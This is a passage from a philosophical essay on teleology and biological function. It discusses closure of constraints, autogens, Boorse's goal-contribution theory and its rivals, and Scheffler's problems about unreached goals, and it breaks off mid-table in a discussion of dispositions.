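Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, use the notion of a constraint to make the idea of self-production more exact. Bich (2024), in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, defines a constraint as a material structure that makes a process possible by limiting how it can go, and that is unaffected by the process while the process lasts. A water pipe constrains the flow of water. An enzyme constrains a chemical reaction, since it speeds the reaction up and comes out of it unchanged.

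Pipes and enzymes both wear out eventually, but a pipe does nothing to replace itself. In a cell, the constraints depend on one another for their upkeep. This is closure of constraints, and a much simplified cell shows how it works:

| Constraint | Process it channels | Constraint on which its upkeep depends |
|---|---|---|
| Enzymes that make fats | The reactions that turn raw materials into fats | Ribosomes, which build new enzymes |
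| Ribosomes | The joining of amino acids into proteins | The membrane, which keeps in the materials for new ribosomes |
| Membrane | The movement of substances in and out | The enzymes, which supply fats for its repair |

An enzyme completes a reaction in a fraction of a second and is unchanged by it. Over hours or days the enzyme breaks down, and the ribosomes must replace it. They can do this only while the membrane keeps their materials from drifting away, and the membrane lasts only while the enzymes supply fats. In the general definition, each constraint C′ depends on another, C″, which in turn depends on C′, directly or through others such as C‴. Here C′ is the enzymes, C″ the ribosomes and C‴ the membrane.

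Mossio and Bich identify the goal of such a system with its own conditions of existence, insofar as its activity affects them. This gives Jonas much of what he wanted. If the enzymes stop working, the cell soon loses the means of making enzymes. A torpedo's sensor controls its rudder, but steering well does nothing to repair the sensor, so the torpedo's goal is separate from its existence. (Mossio and Bich also use closure to explain what parts are for and what it is for them to work as they should.)

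Some theorists say that a cell determines itself, and Bich describes such a system as "cause and effect of itself". This process takes time, and the cell's present activity results from earlier activity, not from its future existence. The enzymes at work this morning help to repair the membrane, and the membrane helps the ribosomes to build enzymes this afternoon. No enzyme molecule helps to make itself. The arrangement lasts, and it exists now because of what its parts did earlier. Unactualized states appear only in statements about dependence, such as that the membrane would fall apart without the enzymes.

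Some causal circles lack closure. Water evaporates from the sea, forms clouds, falls as rain and runs back to the sea, but each stage just turns into the next. The rain does not build anything that channels evaporation. Mossio and Bich argue that outside conditions determine how a circle like this runs, so it has no goal. They leave open whether simpler self-organizing structures have one. Physicists call these structures dissipative because they last only while energy flows through them. The heat of a candle flame, for example, melts and vaporizes the wax that feeds the flame, and sets up air currents that bring it oxygen. In a sense the flame channels the flows that keep it alight, but its shape is hard to tell apart from the flow of air, so it isn't clear that there is a stable constraint.

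Attractor and closure accounts differ on which systems have goals. Bich holds that converging on a final state is not enough for having a goal, because that state is only an effect of the process and plays no causal part in it. On this view, 18 °C is not the thermostat's own goal, however reliably the room returns to it. The thermostat has a goal only in the sense that its designer or user has one. Like Mayr's view, this overlooks the dial's causal role, but it is more plausible as the claim that a thermostat needs nothing.

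### Regulation as well as production

Bich has since argued that closure is too narrow a basis for biological goals. It explains how a cell keeps replacing its parts, but living things also start, stop and adjust their activities as conditions change. He proposes to ground goals in regulatory control, a system's ability to control its own internal processes and behavior in ways that help maintain it.

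*E. coli*, for example, makes large amounts of the enzymes that digest lactose only when lactose is present and glucose, which it uses first, is scarce. Without lactose, a protein attached to the DNA blocks the genes for these enzymes. When lactose arrives, a substance made from it binds to the protein and unblocks the genes. A bacterium that made every enzyme all the time would be unable to adjust, but it could still have closure as long as it found enough food to make up for the waste.

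This kind of regulation resembles what the cyberneticians studied. The blocking protein, like Ashby's second loop, changes how another process works, although it makes a particular change in response to a particular condition instead of trying settings at random. Unlike the cyberneticians, Bich asks what the regulation is for. On his revised account, a system has goals of its own when it maintains itself and also regulates its processes, and the goal is still its own maintenance. This excludes a thermostat, which regulates a room but does not maintain itself, and the imagined wasteful bacterium, which maintains itself with little regulation. The regulatory mechanisms work by detecting present conditions, so the revision does not introduce an appeal to the future.

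It is less clear how self-maintenance can account for all of animals' particular goals. A falcon's goal may be to catch this starling, even though eating a pigeon would keep the falcon alive just as well. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, treat such goals as short-lived attractors in an animal's perception and movement, nested in larger relations of means and ends. For example, the falcon turns in order to catch the starling and catches it in order to eat. Barandiaran and Rama connect these relations to how the animal maintains its whole organization of perceiving and moving. This combination has much to recommend it, because the attractor identifies the particular goal and self-maintenance explains why the goal belongs to the animal.

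But some goals do not contribute to the animal's own maintenance. Pacific salmon swim up rivers to spawn, stop feeding on the way, and die soon after spawning. A salmon that stayed at sea would maintain itself longer. Defenders of closure can say that the organization continues in the offspring, but then the goal is no longer to maintain the individual fish. This weakens the answer to Jonas, who was talking about what an animal needs to go on living.

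### Whether autocatalysis is enough

García-Valdecasas objects that self-production is too easy to achieve. He argues that autocatalytic reactions have the defining features of autopoiesis, even though a mixture of chemicals has no purposes. In 2009 the chemists Tracey Lincoln and Gerald Joyce described an example, a pair of RNA molecules that each join smaller pieces of RNA to form the other. The pair keeps multiplying as long as someone supplies the pieces.

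Maturana and Varela could reply that a cell makes its own boundary, whereas a test tube holds the RNA together. That is reasonable, but someone who relies on closure of constraints alone can't say it, because the definition doesn't mention a boundary. The RNA pair has closure because each molecule channels a reaction that leaves it unchanged, and each depends on the other for its production. Mossio and Bich accept that anything with closure would have a goal, and they expect any such thing to be complex enough to be alive or nearly so. The RNA pair seems too simple for that. Requiring regulation as well would exclude it, since nothing in the pair adjusts the reactions when conditions change. This is a better reason for Bich's revision than the richness of animal behavior.

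García-Valdecasas also objects that theories of closure fail to identify who or what benefits from the activity, and that self-organizing processes tend to destroy the conditions on which they depend. The faster an autocatalytic reaction runs, the sooner it uses up its ingredients, and a candle flame consumes its candle. The second point is true, but it does not show that such processes lack goals, because living things also destroy conditions they depend on. Yeast in grape juice produces the alcohol that eventually stops it from growing.

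Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023), in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, propose a system in which two self-organizing processes keep each other from running down. They call processes such as sugar dissolving in tea "terminal", because these continue until no further change in that direction is possible. A target-directed process instead moves toward a stable value that depends on the system's own organization. In Deacon's model, which he calls an autogen, it works like this:

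1. Two kinds of molecule speed up each other's formation, and the reactions also release a by-product.
2. Molecules of the by-product assemble themselves into a shell. They are most concentrated near the reactions, so the shell tends to enclose the molecules that are producing it.
3. The closed shell cuts the reactions off from new ingredients, and they stop. It also keeps the molecules from drifting apart.
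4. If the shell breaks where there are fresh ingredients, the reactions start again and supply the material for another shell.

The reactions and the growth of the shell would each soon stop without the other. The reacting molecules would disperse or run out of ingredients, and the shell would stop growing when the reactions' by-product ran out. Together, the two processes tend to restore the goal state, a closed shell with both kinds of molecule inside. The chemical link between the processes determines this goal state, because one needs what the other discards. Deacon and García-Valdecasas stress that no unrealized state causes anything. Every step follows from which molecules are present and where they are.

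The model still depends heavily on counterfactuals. A closed shell may drift for a long time with nothing happening inside it. If it has a goal during that time, that is only because of what would happen if it broke near the right ingredients. In this respect it is more like a fragile glass than a falcon in pursuit, which is already correcting its course. Unlike a broken glass, a broken shell can lead to a new one of the same kind.

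The model probably does not identify a beneficiary any better than closure does. If benefiting means lasting longer than one otherwise would, the shell and its contents benefit, but so does a cell whose enzymes repair its membrane. If it means something more, the chemistry does not show what. The model's advantage is that its reactions stop before they scatter their own products, which the RNA pair in its test tube cannot do. Even so, a shell that breaks in plain water is lost, and unlike a bacterium, it cannot detect the danger or move elsewhere.

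## How compensation explains what the parts of a system are for

The whole body has a goal of keeping its temperature near 37 °C, but people also ask what its parts are for. On the goal-contribution theory, a part's function is what it contributes to a goal of the system that contains it. Nagel held a version of this theory, and the philosopher Christopher Boorse developed it in papers from 1976 and 2002.

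*Teleology* quotes Boorse's definition, which comes to this. A part X performs the function Z in a system S at a particular time if:

1. S has a goal, G.
2. X is doing Z at that time.
3. X's doing Z contributes causally to G.

Nagel's version also mentions the system's environment. Neither version explains what a goal is, so one has to identify the system's goal first, for example by finding out what the system compensates for. Identifying the goal must not depend on already knowing what the parts are for, or the theory would be circular.

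### Reading a function off a disturbance

Shivering is a good test because it clearly offsets heat loss. In this invented example, a resting person in a comfortable room produces and loses 100 watts of heat. In a cold room the loss rises to 200 watts. If it takes 240 kilojoules to change the body's temperature by 1 °C, the shortfall of 100 watts cools the body by 1.5 °C in an hour.

| Situation | Heat lost | Resting heat | Heat from shivering | Change in an hour |
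|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable room | 100 W | 100 W | 0 W | None |
| Cold room, shivering | 200 W | 100 W | 100 W | None |
| Cold room, not shivering | 200 W | 100 W | 0 W | −1.5 °C |
| Comfortable room, shivering | 100 W | 100 W | 100 W | +1.5 °C |
| Icy wind, shivering hard | 500 W | 100 W | 300 W | −1.5 °C |

Shivering fits Nagel's pattern of disturbance and compensation. The disturbance is an extra heat loss of 100 watts, and the heat from shivering cancels it, so the function of shivering is to produce heat.

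Shivering has other effects, such as making the teeth chatter. The chattering gets louder as the room gets colder, so it varies with the disturbance just as the heat from shivering does. But if the person bit on a scarf to stop the noise, their temperature would stay the same, whereas it would fall without that heat.

This test works only if nothing else changes. Someone who stopped shivering might start pacing around the room and stay just as warm. The shivering could still have helped keep them warm before the pacing took over.

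In the icy wind, the body cools even though the person is shivering hard. Without the shivering it would cool four times as fast, so shivering still seems to perform its function. "Contributes to G" must therefore include keeping the system closer to G than it would otherwise be.

Parts can also contribute to a system's goal without compensating for anything. The 100 watts of resting heat stay the same whatever the weather, but the body would cool without them. The skull protects the brain without adjusting to anything. On Boorse's definition, such parts can have functions as long as the whole system has a goal. Compensation therefore matters mainly for identifying the goal, and only some parts have functions that one can identify directly from how they respond to a disturbance.

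One activity can also serve several systems. Eating insects helps a bird survive, and Boorse suggests that it may also help the bird's species survive or keep the insect population in balance. A claim about function is therefore incomplete without a specified system and goal.

### What a part does and why it is there

The philosopher Justin Garson distinguishes two questions people may be asking about a function: "What does it do?" and "Why is it there?" The goal-contribution theory answers the first. It explains that shivering replaces lost heat, but not why people have muscles that shiver.

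Feedback explains why someone is shivering now. The brain signals the muscles when nerves detect that the skin and blood have cooled. So compensation can explain why a part is active at a given moment, even though it doesn't explain why the part exists.

The function of a part in a machine often seems to explain why the part is there. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, gives the example of the upright piece of a sundial, which is there because it casts a shadow that shows the time. He argues that this explanation works only because somebody put the piece there for that reason. If a piece of a ruined building had fallen onto a mosaic by chance, and local people had told the time by it for centuries, it could have the same function, but the function would not explain how it got there. Even when someone makes a sundial, the piece is there because the maker believes it will cast a shadow,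 not because of the shadow itself.

Boorse thinks that evolution can help explain why living things have the traits they do. If shivering helped earlier animals survive, this helps explain why so many animals shiver today. But unlike some of his rivals, he leaves this history out of his definition of a function.

### Three rivals

Cummins leaves out goals as well as history. On his view, a part's function is whichever of its capacities we use to explain some capacity of the whole. For example, we can explain people's capacity to stay warm in a cold room by breaking it down into simpler ones: nerves detect cold, the brain signals to muscles, and muscles produce heat by contracting. In this analysis, the function of shivering is to produce heat. If we were instead explaining how people become exhausted in the cold, its function would be to use up the body's sugar.

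Cummins also argued against defining functions by what helps a system work properly. A system works properly when it performs its functions, so this definition explains each function by another, without end. The goal-contribution theory can avoid this regress. We can find out that the body regulates its temperature, keeping it near 37 °C, without asking what the regulation is for, even though it may help the body survive.

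Another of his objections is harder to answer. If flying stopped helping pigeons to survive, we would still say that their wings were for flying. Boorse takes survival and reproduction to be an organism's highest goals, so on his account the wings would seem to lose their function. Boorse could reply that a pigeon also has the goal of getting home, and that its wings contribute to this whether or not getting home benefits it. I think this reply works, but it means that not all biological functions depend on survival and reproduction.

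Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z if:

- X is there because it does Z.
- Z results from X's being there.

Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and others explain why animals shiver by appealing to the effects of shivering in earlier generations. Animals that shivered in the cold survived more often than those that did not, and their descendants inherited the tendency. Since the warmth that explains present shivering was produced by past shivering, the explanation does not require shivering to be caused by the warmth it will itself produce.

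Cummins objected to explanations of this kind. An animal has a part because its genes specify one, and he argued that the success or failure of animals cannot alter the genetic plan. Natural selection only removes bad plans. That is true, but an animal inherits its plan from ancestors that survived long enough to reproduce. If a part helped them do so, its effects are among the causes of the same part in their descendants.

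Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, look for a similar loop within the life of a single organism. Their account relies on closure, in which parts depend on one another for their upkeep. A part has a function if it meets three conditions:

1. It contributes to maintaining the organization of the system.
2. That organization produces and maintains the part.
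3. The system produces different parts that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

Muscles keep the heart warm enough to beat by shivering, and the heart supplies the muscles with blood. The muscles therefore still exist partly because of their own earlier activity. Oxygen meets the first condition because it helps maintain the body, but it fails the second because the body does not produce it. Mossio and colleagues therefore call it useful rather than functional. They exclude candle flames with the third condition, because all of a flame's chemical components add to a single contribution.

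### Where the four theories disagree

All four theories imply that the function of shivering is to produce heat, although Cummins would add "relative to this analysis". They differ more on other cases. The selection theory in this table is the later form of Wright's account.

| Case | Goal contribution | Causal roles (Cummins) | Natural selection | Organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The heart's pumping | A function | A function | A function | A function |
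| The heart's sounds | A function only if they help often enough | A function relative to a rather pointless analysis | Not a function | Perhaps a secondary function |
| A pig's ears that once scared off a wolf | They performed the function but do not have it | A function relative to an analysis of the escape | Not a function | Apparently a function, though a rare one |
| A heart too weak to pump properly | It malfunctions | It lacks the function | It malfunctions | It malfunctions |
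| A new organ that happens to block infections | A function | A function | Not a function yet | A function |
| A leak that stops people from mending it | Not a function | A function relative to an analysis of why the leak lasts | Not a function | Not a function |

People knew that the heart is for pumping long before they knew about natural selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions William Harvey's seventeenth-century description of the heart's function as a challenge to the selection theory. Millikan answers that her theory is about what functions are, not what people mean by the word. That seems fair, since people also knew a good deal about water before they knew its chemical composition.

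Heart sounds pose a problem for the goal-contribution theory because doctors use them to detect disease, which can help a patient survive. Boorse faces the same problem with noses, which hold up glasses. He accepts that if most people wore glasses, holding them up would become a normal function of the nose. Mossio and colleagues similarly distinguish the heart's primary function of pumping from a possible secondary function of making a noise, which would depend on a more complex organization that includes medicine. These answers seem less strange if the system is the patient and doctor together, rather than just the patient's body.

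Cummins considers an analysis of the body's "circulatory noise". Each part of the circulatory system makes its own sound, and the heart explains why the whole noise throbs and changes tempo. This is true, but he thinks describing it in terms of functions adds little. Such descriptions are most useful when parts work together to do something much more sophisticated than any of them does alone, and different in kind. The circulatory noise is just a combination of smaller noises. He admits that this is a matter of degree, so he can say it is pointless to mention the function of heart sounds, but he cannot quite rule out that they have one.

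In *Teleological functional explanations*, Capraru imagines a pig whose ears rose so eerily in the moonlight that a wolf ran away. Boorse can say that the ears performed a function that night even though scaring wolves is not their function. He says the same about a soldier's pocketbook that stops a bullet. If either effect happened often enough, it would become a function of the ears or the pocketbook, and Boorse accepts that "often enough" is vague. For Mossio and colleagues, how often a contribution occurs makes no difference. On their account, the ears therefore seem to have a function, because the pig's body produces them, while the pocketbook is merely useful.

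A weak heart does not contribute much to any goal, so the goal-contribution theory needs some way to say that pumping is still its function. Boorse looks at other hearts. This one belongs to a type whose members typically pump well enough to help their owners survive, whereas a wooden spoon, which can't pump either, does not. The obvious difficulty is an epidemic that weakened nearly everyone's heart. Boorse replies that we should count over a longer period, just as eyes would not lose their function if the whole Earth went dark for two days. According to *Teleology*, the period he has in mind seems to be somewhere between two lifetimes and a thousand years. The selection theory needs no such statistics, because what hearts did in the past is already part of its definition. (Whether either approach captures the sense in which a heart is "supposed" to pump is a further question about norms.)

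According to Mossio and colleagues, a defective part meets their second and third conditions but not the first. The effect of the defect depends on the part. People cannot live unless something circulates their blood, but someone who loses their sight can find other ways of getting food and moving around. Their body then maintains itself in a way that no longer depends on the eyes.

Boorse discusses a man who, through a mutation, has a bursa of Fabricius, a part of the immune system that birds have and people normally do not. If it blocked viral infections throughout his life, Boorse thinks it would be natural to call this its function. I agree, but a selection theorist would not. The organ exists because of a mutation, and blocking infections had nothing to do with it, so anyone who wants functions to explain why parts exist has to deny that this organ has one yet. Much of the disagreement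 between the two theories is therefore about which of Garson's questions a function should answer.

### The leaking hose

Boorse devised the last case as an objection to Wright. A rubber hose carrying chlorine gas to a laser breaks. A scientist notices, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend the hose. The break is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because the break is there. The break meets both parts of Wright's definition, but surely it is not for releasing gas.

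The selection theory excludes this case because breaks in hoses have no descendants that inherit their features. Mossio and colleagues can exclude it too, since the leak does not produce a set of different parts that maintain one another.

The goal-contribution theory need not count leaking as a goal of the apparatus, because nothing in the apparatus adjusts to keep the leak going. If several people try to mend the hose, one after another, and the gas knocks each of them out, the leak does persist through a series of disturbances. But the gas comes out at the same rate whether or not anyone approaches, so the leak is more like a bathtub with the tap running than a toilet tank. If a sensor detected people approaching and released extra gas to stop them, it would be much more reasonable to say that the apparatus had the goal of keeping them away and that the extra gas had a function.

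So the hose example is a good objection to Wright's definition but not to the goal-contribution theory, provided that having a goal requires real compensation. If lasting a long time were enough to have a goal, the example would count against both.

### Substitutes

The philosopher Carl Hempel asked in 1959 whether one could explain the presence of a part by deducing it from what it does. As Cummins recounts the attempt, the argument for shivering would go roughly like this:

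1. Someone's temperature is steady in a cold room.
2. It can be steady there only if something makes up for the extra 100 watts of heat loss.
3. Shivering would make up for it.
4. Therefore, this person is shivering.

It doesn't follow that the person is shivering, because they might be pacing around or wearing a warm coat instead. The argument becomes valid if the third step says that *only* shivering would make up for the loss, but then that step is false. Hempel saw that the same dilemma arises for the heart, since an artificial pump can also circulate blood.

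Nagel chose the second version of the argument, replying that as far as we know green plants cannot carry out photosynthesis without chlorophyll. Cummins points out that this does not help with hearts. One could limit the claim to normal circumstances, in which no surgeon has altered the animal and a heart is necessary, but the left kidney would still not be necessary for removing waste, because most people have two kidneys and can live with one. It would be odd to conclude that the left kidney has no function.

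The better a body can compensate, the worse the problem gets. Consider three bodies that all stay at 37 °C in the cold room:

- The first can only shiver. It must be getting 100 watts from shivering.
- The second can also save up to 60 watts by narrowing the blood vessels in its skin. It must be getting at least 40 watts from shivering.
- The third can do both of these things and can also produce up to 60 watts by burning brown fat, as newborn babies do. It may not be shivering at all.

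The third body is the best at keeping warm, but its steady temperature is the weakest evidence that it is shivering. This creates a tension between two of Nagel's views. He thought that goal-directed systems can reach the same state by different paths, but his account of functional explanation requires a particular part to be necessary. Both can be true of the same system. A thermostat with a single boiler can cope with all sorts of weather and still depend completely on the boiler. But when a system can also compensate for the loss of a part, as living things often can, that part is not necessary, even though the system is still goal-directed.

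We can still deduce from the steady temperature that something is making up for the lost heat, even if we cannot tell what. Cummins says that, in the same way, we can deduce from circulation that there are "circulators", but not that there are hearts. If we know what the other parts are doing, we can also work out how much a particular part must do. For example, if the second body is saving exactly 60 watts through its skin, it must be producing 40 by shivering.

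We can also reason from the parts to the goal. If an animal's heart beats normally and everything else is in place, its blood will circulate. This explains the circulation even if a pump could have done the same job, and the same kind of explanation works for an animal with two kidneys. Cummins thinks that functional explanations in science work like this. Photosynthesis gives biologists good evidence that a plant contains chlorophyll, but it does not explain why the chlorophyll is there. We can likewise work out a building's height from its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height.

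### Capraru's combination

To explain why a particular part is there and not a substitute, we need to know its history. Capraru combines history with the cyberneticians' idea of a goal. He rejects the goal-contribution theory itself, and does not think that the states toward which systems plastically adjust are enough for teleology. He therefore calls them "homestates" instead of goals, after the homing of pigeons. (His "plastic" covers both plasticity and persistence in Nagel's sense.)

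On his account, a thing has the function of causing an effect if the causal explanation of its origin puts it under a norm to cause that effect and thereby help whatever produced it toward a homestate. By "norm" he means any measure from which something can depart, such as an average, and not necessarily a standard that anyone ought to meet. People shiver partly because their ancestors stayed warm by shivering, and staying warm was one of those ancestors' homestates. It is therefore normal for shivering to warm people.

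Unlike many who explain function by history, Capraru does not require natural selection. He uses Philip Kitcher's example of moths whose wing pattern hides them from predators. A few moths appear with an even better pattern, but insecticide happens to kill them. Selection has not recently favored the common pattern over its rivals, but the pattern has gone on hiding moths, and surely that is still its function. This is a good reason to look at what a part did for its owner's ancestors, and not only at whether it did better than the alternatives.

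The account can also explain parts that serve another organism. The parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* makes infected rodents seek out cats, and the parasite can reproduce when a cat eats the rodent. This behavior does nothing to maintain the rodent, or the rodent and parasite together, so Capraru argues that it is a counterexample to the organizational account. On his own account, the parasite produces the behavior, which helps the parasite toward one of its homestates.

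Capraru is less convincing about accidents. Suppose that the pig whose ears scared off the wolf later had a descendant called Porky. Capraru accepts that the escape helped to cause Porky's existence but denies that it explains why Porky exists. He compares this with the marriage of Emperor Franz Joseph's parents, which was among the causes of the First World War but does not explain it. He is right about the war, but the marriage does help to explain why Franz Joseph existed, and this seems to be the closer parallel to Porky. The main difference between the ears' usefulness for hearing and their effect on the wolf seems to be that ears have helped pigs to hear countless times. Capraru allows for this by saying that pigs' ears would gain a second function if they scared off wolves often enough, but he then needs a vague threshold for "often enough", much as Boorse does.

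Capraru also has to explain how parts lose functions. Ostriches have wings partly because their distant ancestors flew, but their wings are no longer for flying. He says recent ancestors count for more than distant ones, so what wings did long ago no longer affects what is normal for them. This gives the right result, though he does not say how quickly older ancestors should stop counting.

The account also has the same difficulty with new parts as the selection theory. Capraru accepts that Swampman, an exact copy of a man that forms by accident in a swamp, would have no parts with functions, because none of them would have the right history. Swampman would shiver in a cold room and stay at 37 °C just as the original man would. On the goal-contribution theory, his shivering would already have the function of keeping him warm on his first day.

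For ordinary bodies, though, the combination deals well with Hempel's problem, because it does not involve deducing shivering from a steady temperature. Ancestors with more brown fat might have stayed just as warm without shivering. People shiver because their actual ancestors had muscles that could shiver and passed them on. The homestate of a steady temperature helps explain why producing heat counts as the function of shivering and making teeth chatter does not.

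## Goals that are never reached

Shivering usually warms the body, so it is fairly easy to tell what it is for. But a cat may wait all afternoon at a mousehole with no mouse in it, and it still seems obvious that the cat was trying to catch a mouse. A theory that identifies goals by the outcomes that behavior reaches can't identify this goal, because the only outcome is that the cat eventually walks away. The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two difficulties about such cases, first in *Thoughts on teleology* (1958) and then in a 1963 book.

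### A target that does not exist

According to Rosenblueth and colleagues, reaching a goal requires "some signals from the goal" at some time. Scheffler's first difficulty is that a cat waiting for a mouse that isn't there gets no feedback from its goal, so its waiting would not count as teleological. Neither would the nineteenth-century astronomers' search for Vulcan, a nonexistent planet that some of them expected to find between Mercury and the Sun. *Teleology* gives the similar example of scientists searching hopelessly for an element, and adds that such a search can't be plastic either, since there are no alternative routes to something that never exists.

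Much of this difficulty disappears if the signals that correct errors don't have to come from the goal, as with the thermostat. When the astronomers found nothing in one patch of sky, they could look in another, guided by light from the sky rather than from Vulcan. The cat can also correct its behavior, and will move if someone puts a chair between it and the hole.

A heat-seeking missile fired into an empty sky is a harder case. If its sensor detects no heat and it flies straight on, its flight looks the same as an unguided rocket's. If it has a goal, that must be because of how it is built, or because of what it would do if an aircraft appeared.

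Braithwaite's definition doesn't mention signals, so the first difficulty doesn't affect it. But it does require the behavior to have G as its outcome. Tugby reports that Lowell Nissen called theories like this "trial and success" theories, because they make no provision for failure. On such a theory, a prototype missile that missed on its only flight would not have had a goal.

### Mice, birds and cream

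Scheffler saw that Braithwaite could drop the requirement that the behavior actually lead to G. But this produces a second difficulty, which he called the difficulty of multiple goals. A cat crouching at a mousehole would go after a mouse that came out, but it would also drink a bowl of cream if someone put one down nearby. The mouse might run left or right, and the bowl might be in any of several places, so each outcome has a variancy with many members. The crouching is therefore plastic with respect to both outcomes, even though nobody thinks the cat is crouching there to get cream.

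*Teleology* gives the example of a baby who cries at night while its parents sleep through it. The baby might have wanted milk, play or a cuddle, and the crying fits all three. If having a goal consists in a pattern of behavior, and the pattern fits three goals equally well, then the problem goes beyond what the parents can find out, because nothing makes one of those goals the baby's real one.

Even when a cat catches a mouse, its success can't be what gave it that goal. Suppose two cats are crouching in exactly the same way at two holes, and an hour later a mouse comes out of one hole and the cat there catches it. It would be very odd if that cat had been hunting mice all along and the other had not.

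Varying the causes of the crouching, instead of what happens afterward, helps identify the cat's goal. The cat would probably move if someone moved the smell and scratching of mice to a different hole, but it would stay where it was if someone moved the cream from the refrigerator to a cupboard. The crouching depends on signs of mice and not on signs of cream, although the cat would be happy with either. But a cat whose owner had often pushed a saucer of cream out of the hole might well be waiting for cream.

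This test does not settle everything. If a vole smells and sounds much like a mouse, the cat will crouch at a vole's hole too, and its goal is probably less specific than the word "mouse" suggests.

### What the cat would do

The usual repair is to say what the cat would do if a mouse appeared. Tugby thinks that this gives the system-property theory its best chance, and formulates it roughly as follows:

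A cat's crouching by a hole is directed at catching a mouse if and only if the cat would catch a mouse if one came out, adjusting its behavior as necessary.

The second half of this definition does not use the word "goal", and it can be true when there is no mouse. It has the same form as a simple analysis of dispositions:

Something has the disposition to do M in circumstances C if and only if, if it were in C, it would do M.

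According to one analysis, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if someone struck it. In the 1990s philosophers found several kinds of counterexample to this analysis. Tugby points out that critics of the system-property theory had already raised very similar ones.

| What goes wrong | Example with a disposition | Example with a goal |
|---|---|---|
| The property vanishes when the test begins | A live wire goes dead when a conductor touches it | A cat loses interest in a mouse when its owner offers salmon |
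| The property stays, but something blocks success | Boron rods prevent a chain reaction in uranium | Unusual shadows disorient a hunting bird |
| The behavior fits a property that the thing does not have | Someone tears a foam dish apart because of the noise it makes | A bird that is trying to kill its prey only wounds it |

C. B. Martin used the example of a wire to challenge the view that a wire is live if and only if current would flow from it into a conductor that touched it. He imagined a machine, an "electro-fink", that switches off the power at the instant of contact. No current would flow, but the wire is live until something touches it. Similarly, suppose that the cat's owner is standing by with some salmon and would hold it out as soon as a mouse appeared. The cat would then forget about the mouse. It is still hunting mice now, even though it would not chase a mouse if one appeared.

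Nissen had published similar cases in 1981, 13 years before Martin. In one, a person wants to unlock a door but would give up on seeing an intimidating lock. In another, a person wants to lift a heavy weight but would pull a muscle as soon as they tried. *Teleology* adds a dog pawing at the door of a cave, trying to get out. If someone opened the door, the dog would feel the freezing air on its nose and decide to stay.

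One could exclude these cases by adding "provided that its goal did not change", but this uses the word "goal", which is what needed explaining. In 1997, David Lewis suggested a better proviso for dispositions, which is that the thing keeps the physical property responsible for the disposition for as long as the effect takes. The wire, for example, would have to stay connected to the power. For the cat, certain states of its brain and body would have to stay the same until it has had time to catch the mouse.

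Tugby leaves open how to specify these states. If they can only be described as "the states of wanting a mouse", the definition is still circular. But a physiologist could in principle describe them without mentioning wants, though nobody can yet do this for a cat. It is easy for a thermostat, since one only has to suppose that the dial and wiring stay as they are.

Nissen's second case also shows how goals differ from ordinary dispositions. The person with the pulled muscle has lost the ability to lift the weight but may want to lift it as much as ever, unlike the person at the door, who stops wanting to open it. People often have goals they cannot achieve, whereas a glass that could not break under any circumstances would not be fragile.

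### Blocked and imitated goals

Lewis's proviso doesn't help when something outside the system gets in the way. Alexander Bird's example is a pile of uranium disposed to undergo a chain reaction when it goes above a critical mass. Inserting boron rods prevents the reaction because the rods absorb the radiation. The uranium itself has not changed, so the pile seems to keep its disposition. Tugby's parallel is a bird of prey in a place where its prey often casts strange shadows. The bird keeps everything that makes it a hunter, but the shadows confuse it and it misses.

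The bird would probably succeed somewhere else. If the definition relies on this, it has to specify which other places count, because almost any animal would hunt successfully where prey was easy enough to catch.

In the third kind of case, the counterfactual is true but the property is missing. Lewis imagined a foam dish that isn't fragile but makes an annoying noise when struck. The "Hater of Styrofoam", who is nearby, would hear the noise and rip the dish apart, so the dish would break if someone struck it. Douglas Ehring's parallel case, from 1984, is a bird of prey that systematically misses and generally only wounds its prey. Its actual and counterfactual behavior both suggest that its goal is to wound, though its real goal is to kill. Tugby thinks Scheffler's bowl of cream is a similar case, since the cat would behave as if cream had been its goal.

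Ehring's bird is less of a problem if one considers more than one counterfactual. Suppose the bird came across an animal that was already wounded. It would have a reason to attack if its goal were to kill, but not if its goal were to wound. One could also check whether the bird's strikes become deadlier with practice. If every such test pointed to wounding, there would be little reason to think its goal was to kill, and the example works only because Ehring stipulates that it is.

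A machine that always overshoots is a harder case. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine that swings more and more widely and misses the light. If its feedback is bad enough, it would miss wherever the light was, so no counterfactual about reaching the light is true of it. But it turns back toward the light each time it overshoots, so its goal can be identified by which errors it responds to rather than by what it would achieve.

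### Unless an obstacle intervenes

In 1976 the philosopher Andrew Woodfield considered how Braithwaite might account for behavior that fails to reach its goal. He suggested, in effect, that the behavior would have reached the goal if there had been no obstacles, and he counted the absence of anything essential as an obstacle. This seems to cover the examples of the shadows, the salmon and the missing mouse.

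It is hard to say what counts as an obstacle. If an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, the clause is trivial. The cat would catch a mouse unless something prevented it, but a brick lying in a garden would also reach the Moon unless something prevented it. On this definition, the brick's weight and the absence of a rocket are both obstacles. Bricks would then have the goal of reaching the Moon, along with every other goal they could physically reach.

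Listing the obstacles would avoid this, but there are indefinitely many ways to fail to catch a mouse. A third option is to say that the outcome would occur in "ideal" conditions. *Teleology* objects that we can't say which conditions are ideal until we know the dog's goal. Freezing weather outside the cave may be ideal if the dog wants to cool down, but not if it wants to go for a walk.

Nagel's definition suggests a better approach, which is to specify the disturbances the system can deal with. "The missile will hit an aircraft that turns at up to 10 degrees per second" is not trivial, because it could be false. It also allows for failure, since the actual aircraft may turn faster. This approach works for many machines that sometimes fail, but not for the machine that always overshoots, and it doesn't show whether the cat was after a mouse or cream.

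### Success in enough cases

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed in 2008 that something is disposed to do M in circumstances C if it would do M in "a suitable proportion" of the cases in which C holds. A fragile glass doesn't have to break every time someone drops it, and a cat hunting mice wouldn't have to catch every mouse that appeared. The salmon and shadow cases then look much less serious, because they are only some of the cases in which the animal would fail.

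The proportion depends on which cases one counts and how much weight each gets. In this invented example, two cats crouch at mouseholes in different houses. They have the same skill and behave the same way, but the second cat's owner nearly always has salmon ready.

| If a mouse appears and | Chance that the cat catches it | Share of cases in the first house | Share of cases in the second house |
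|---|---|---|---|
| nothing interferes | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| the owner offers salmon | 0% | 10% | 80% |
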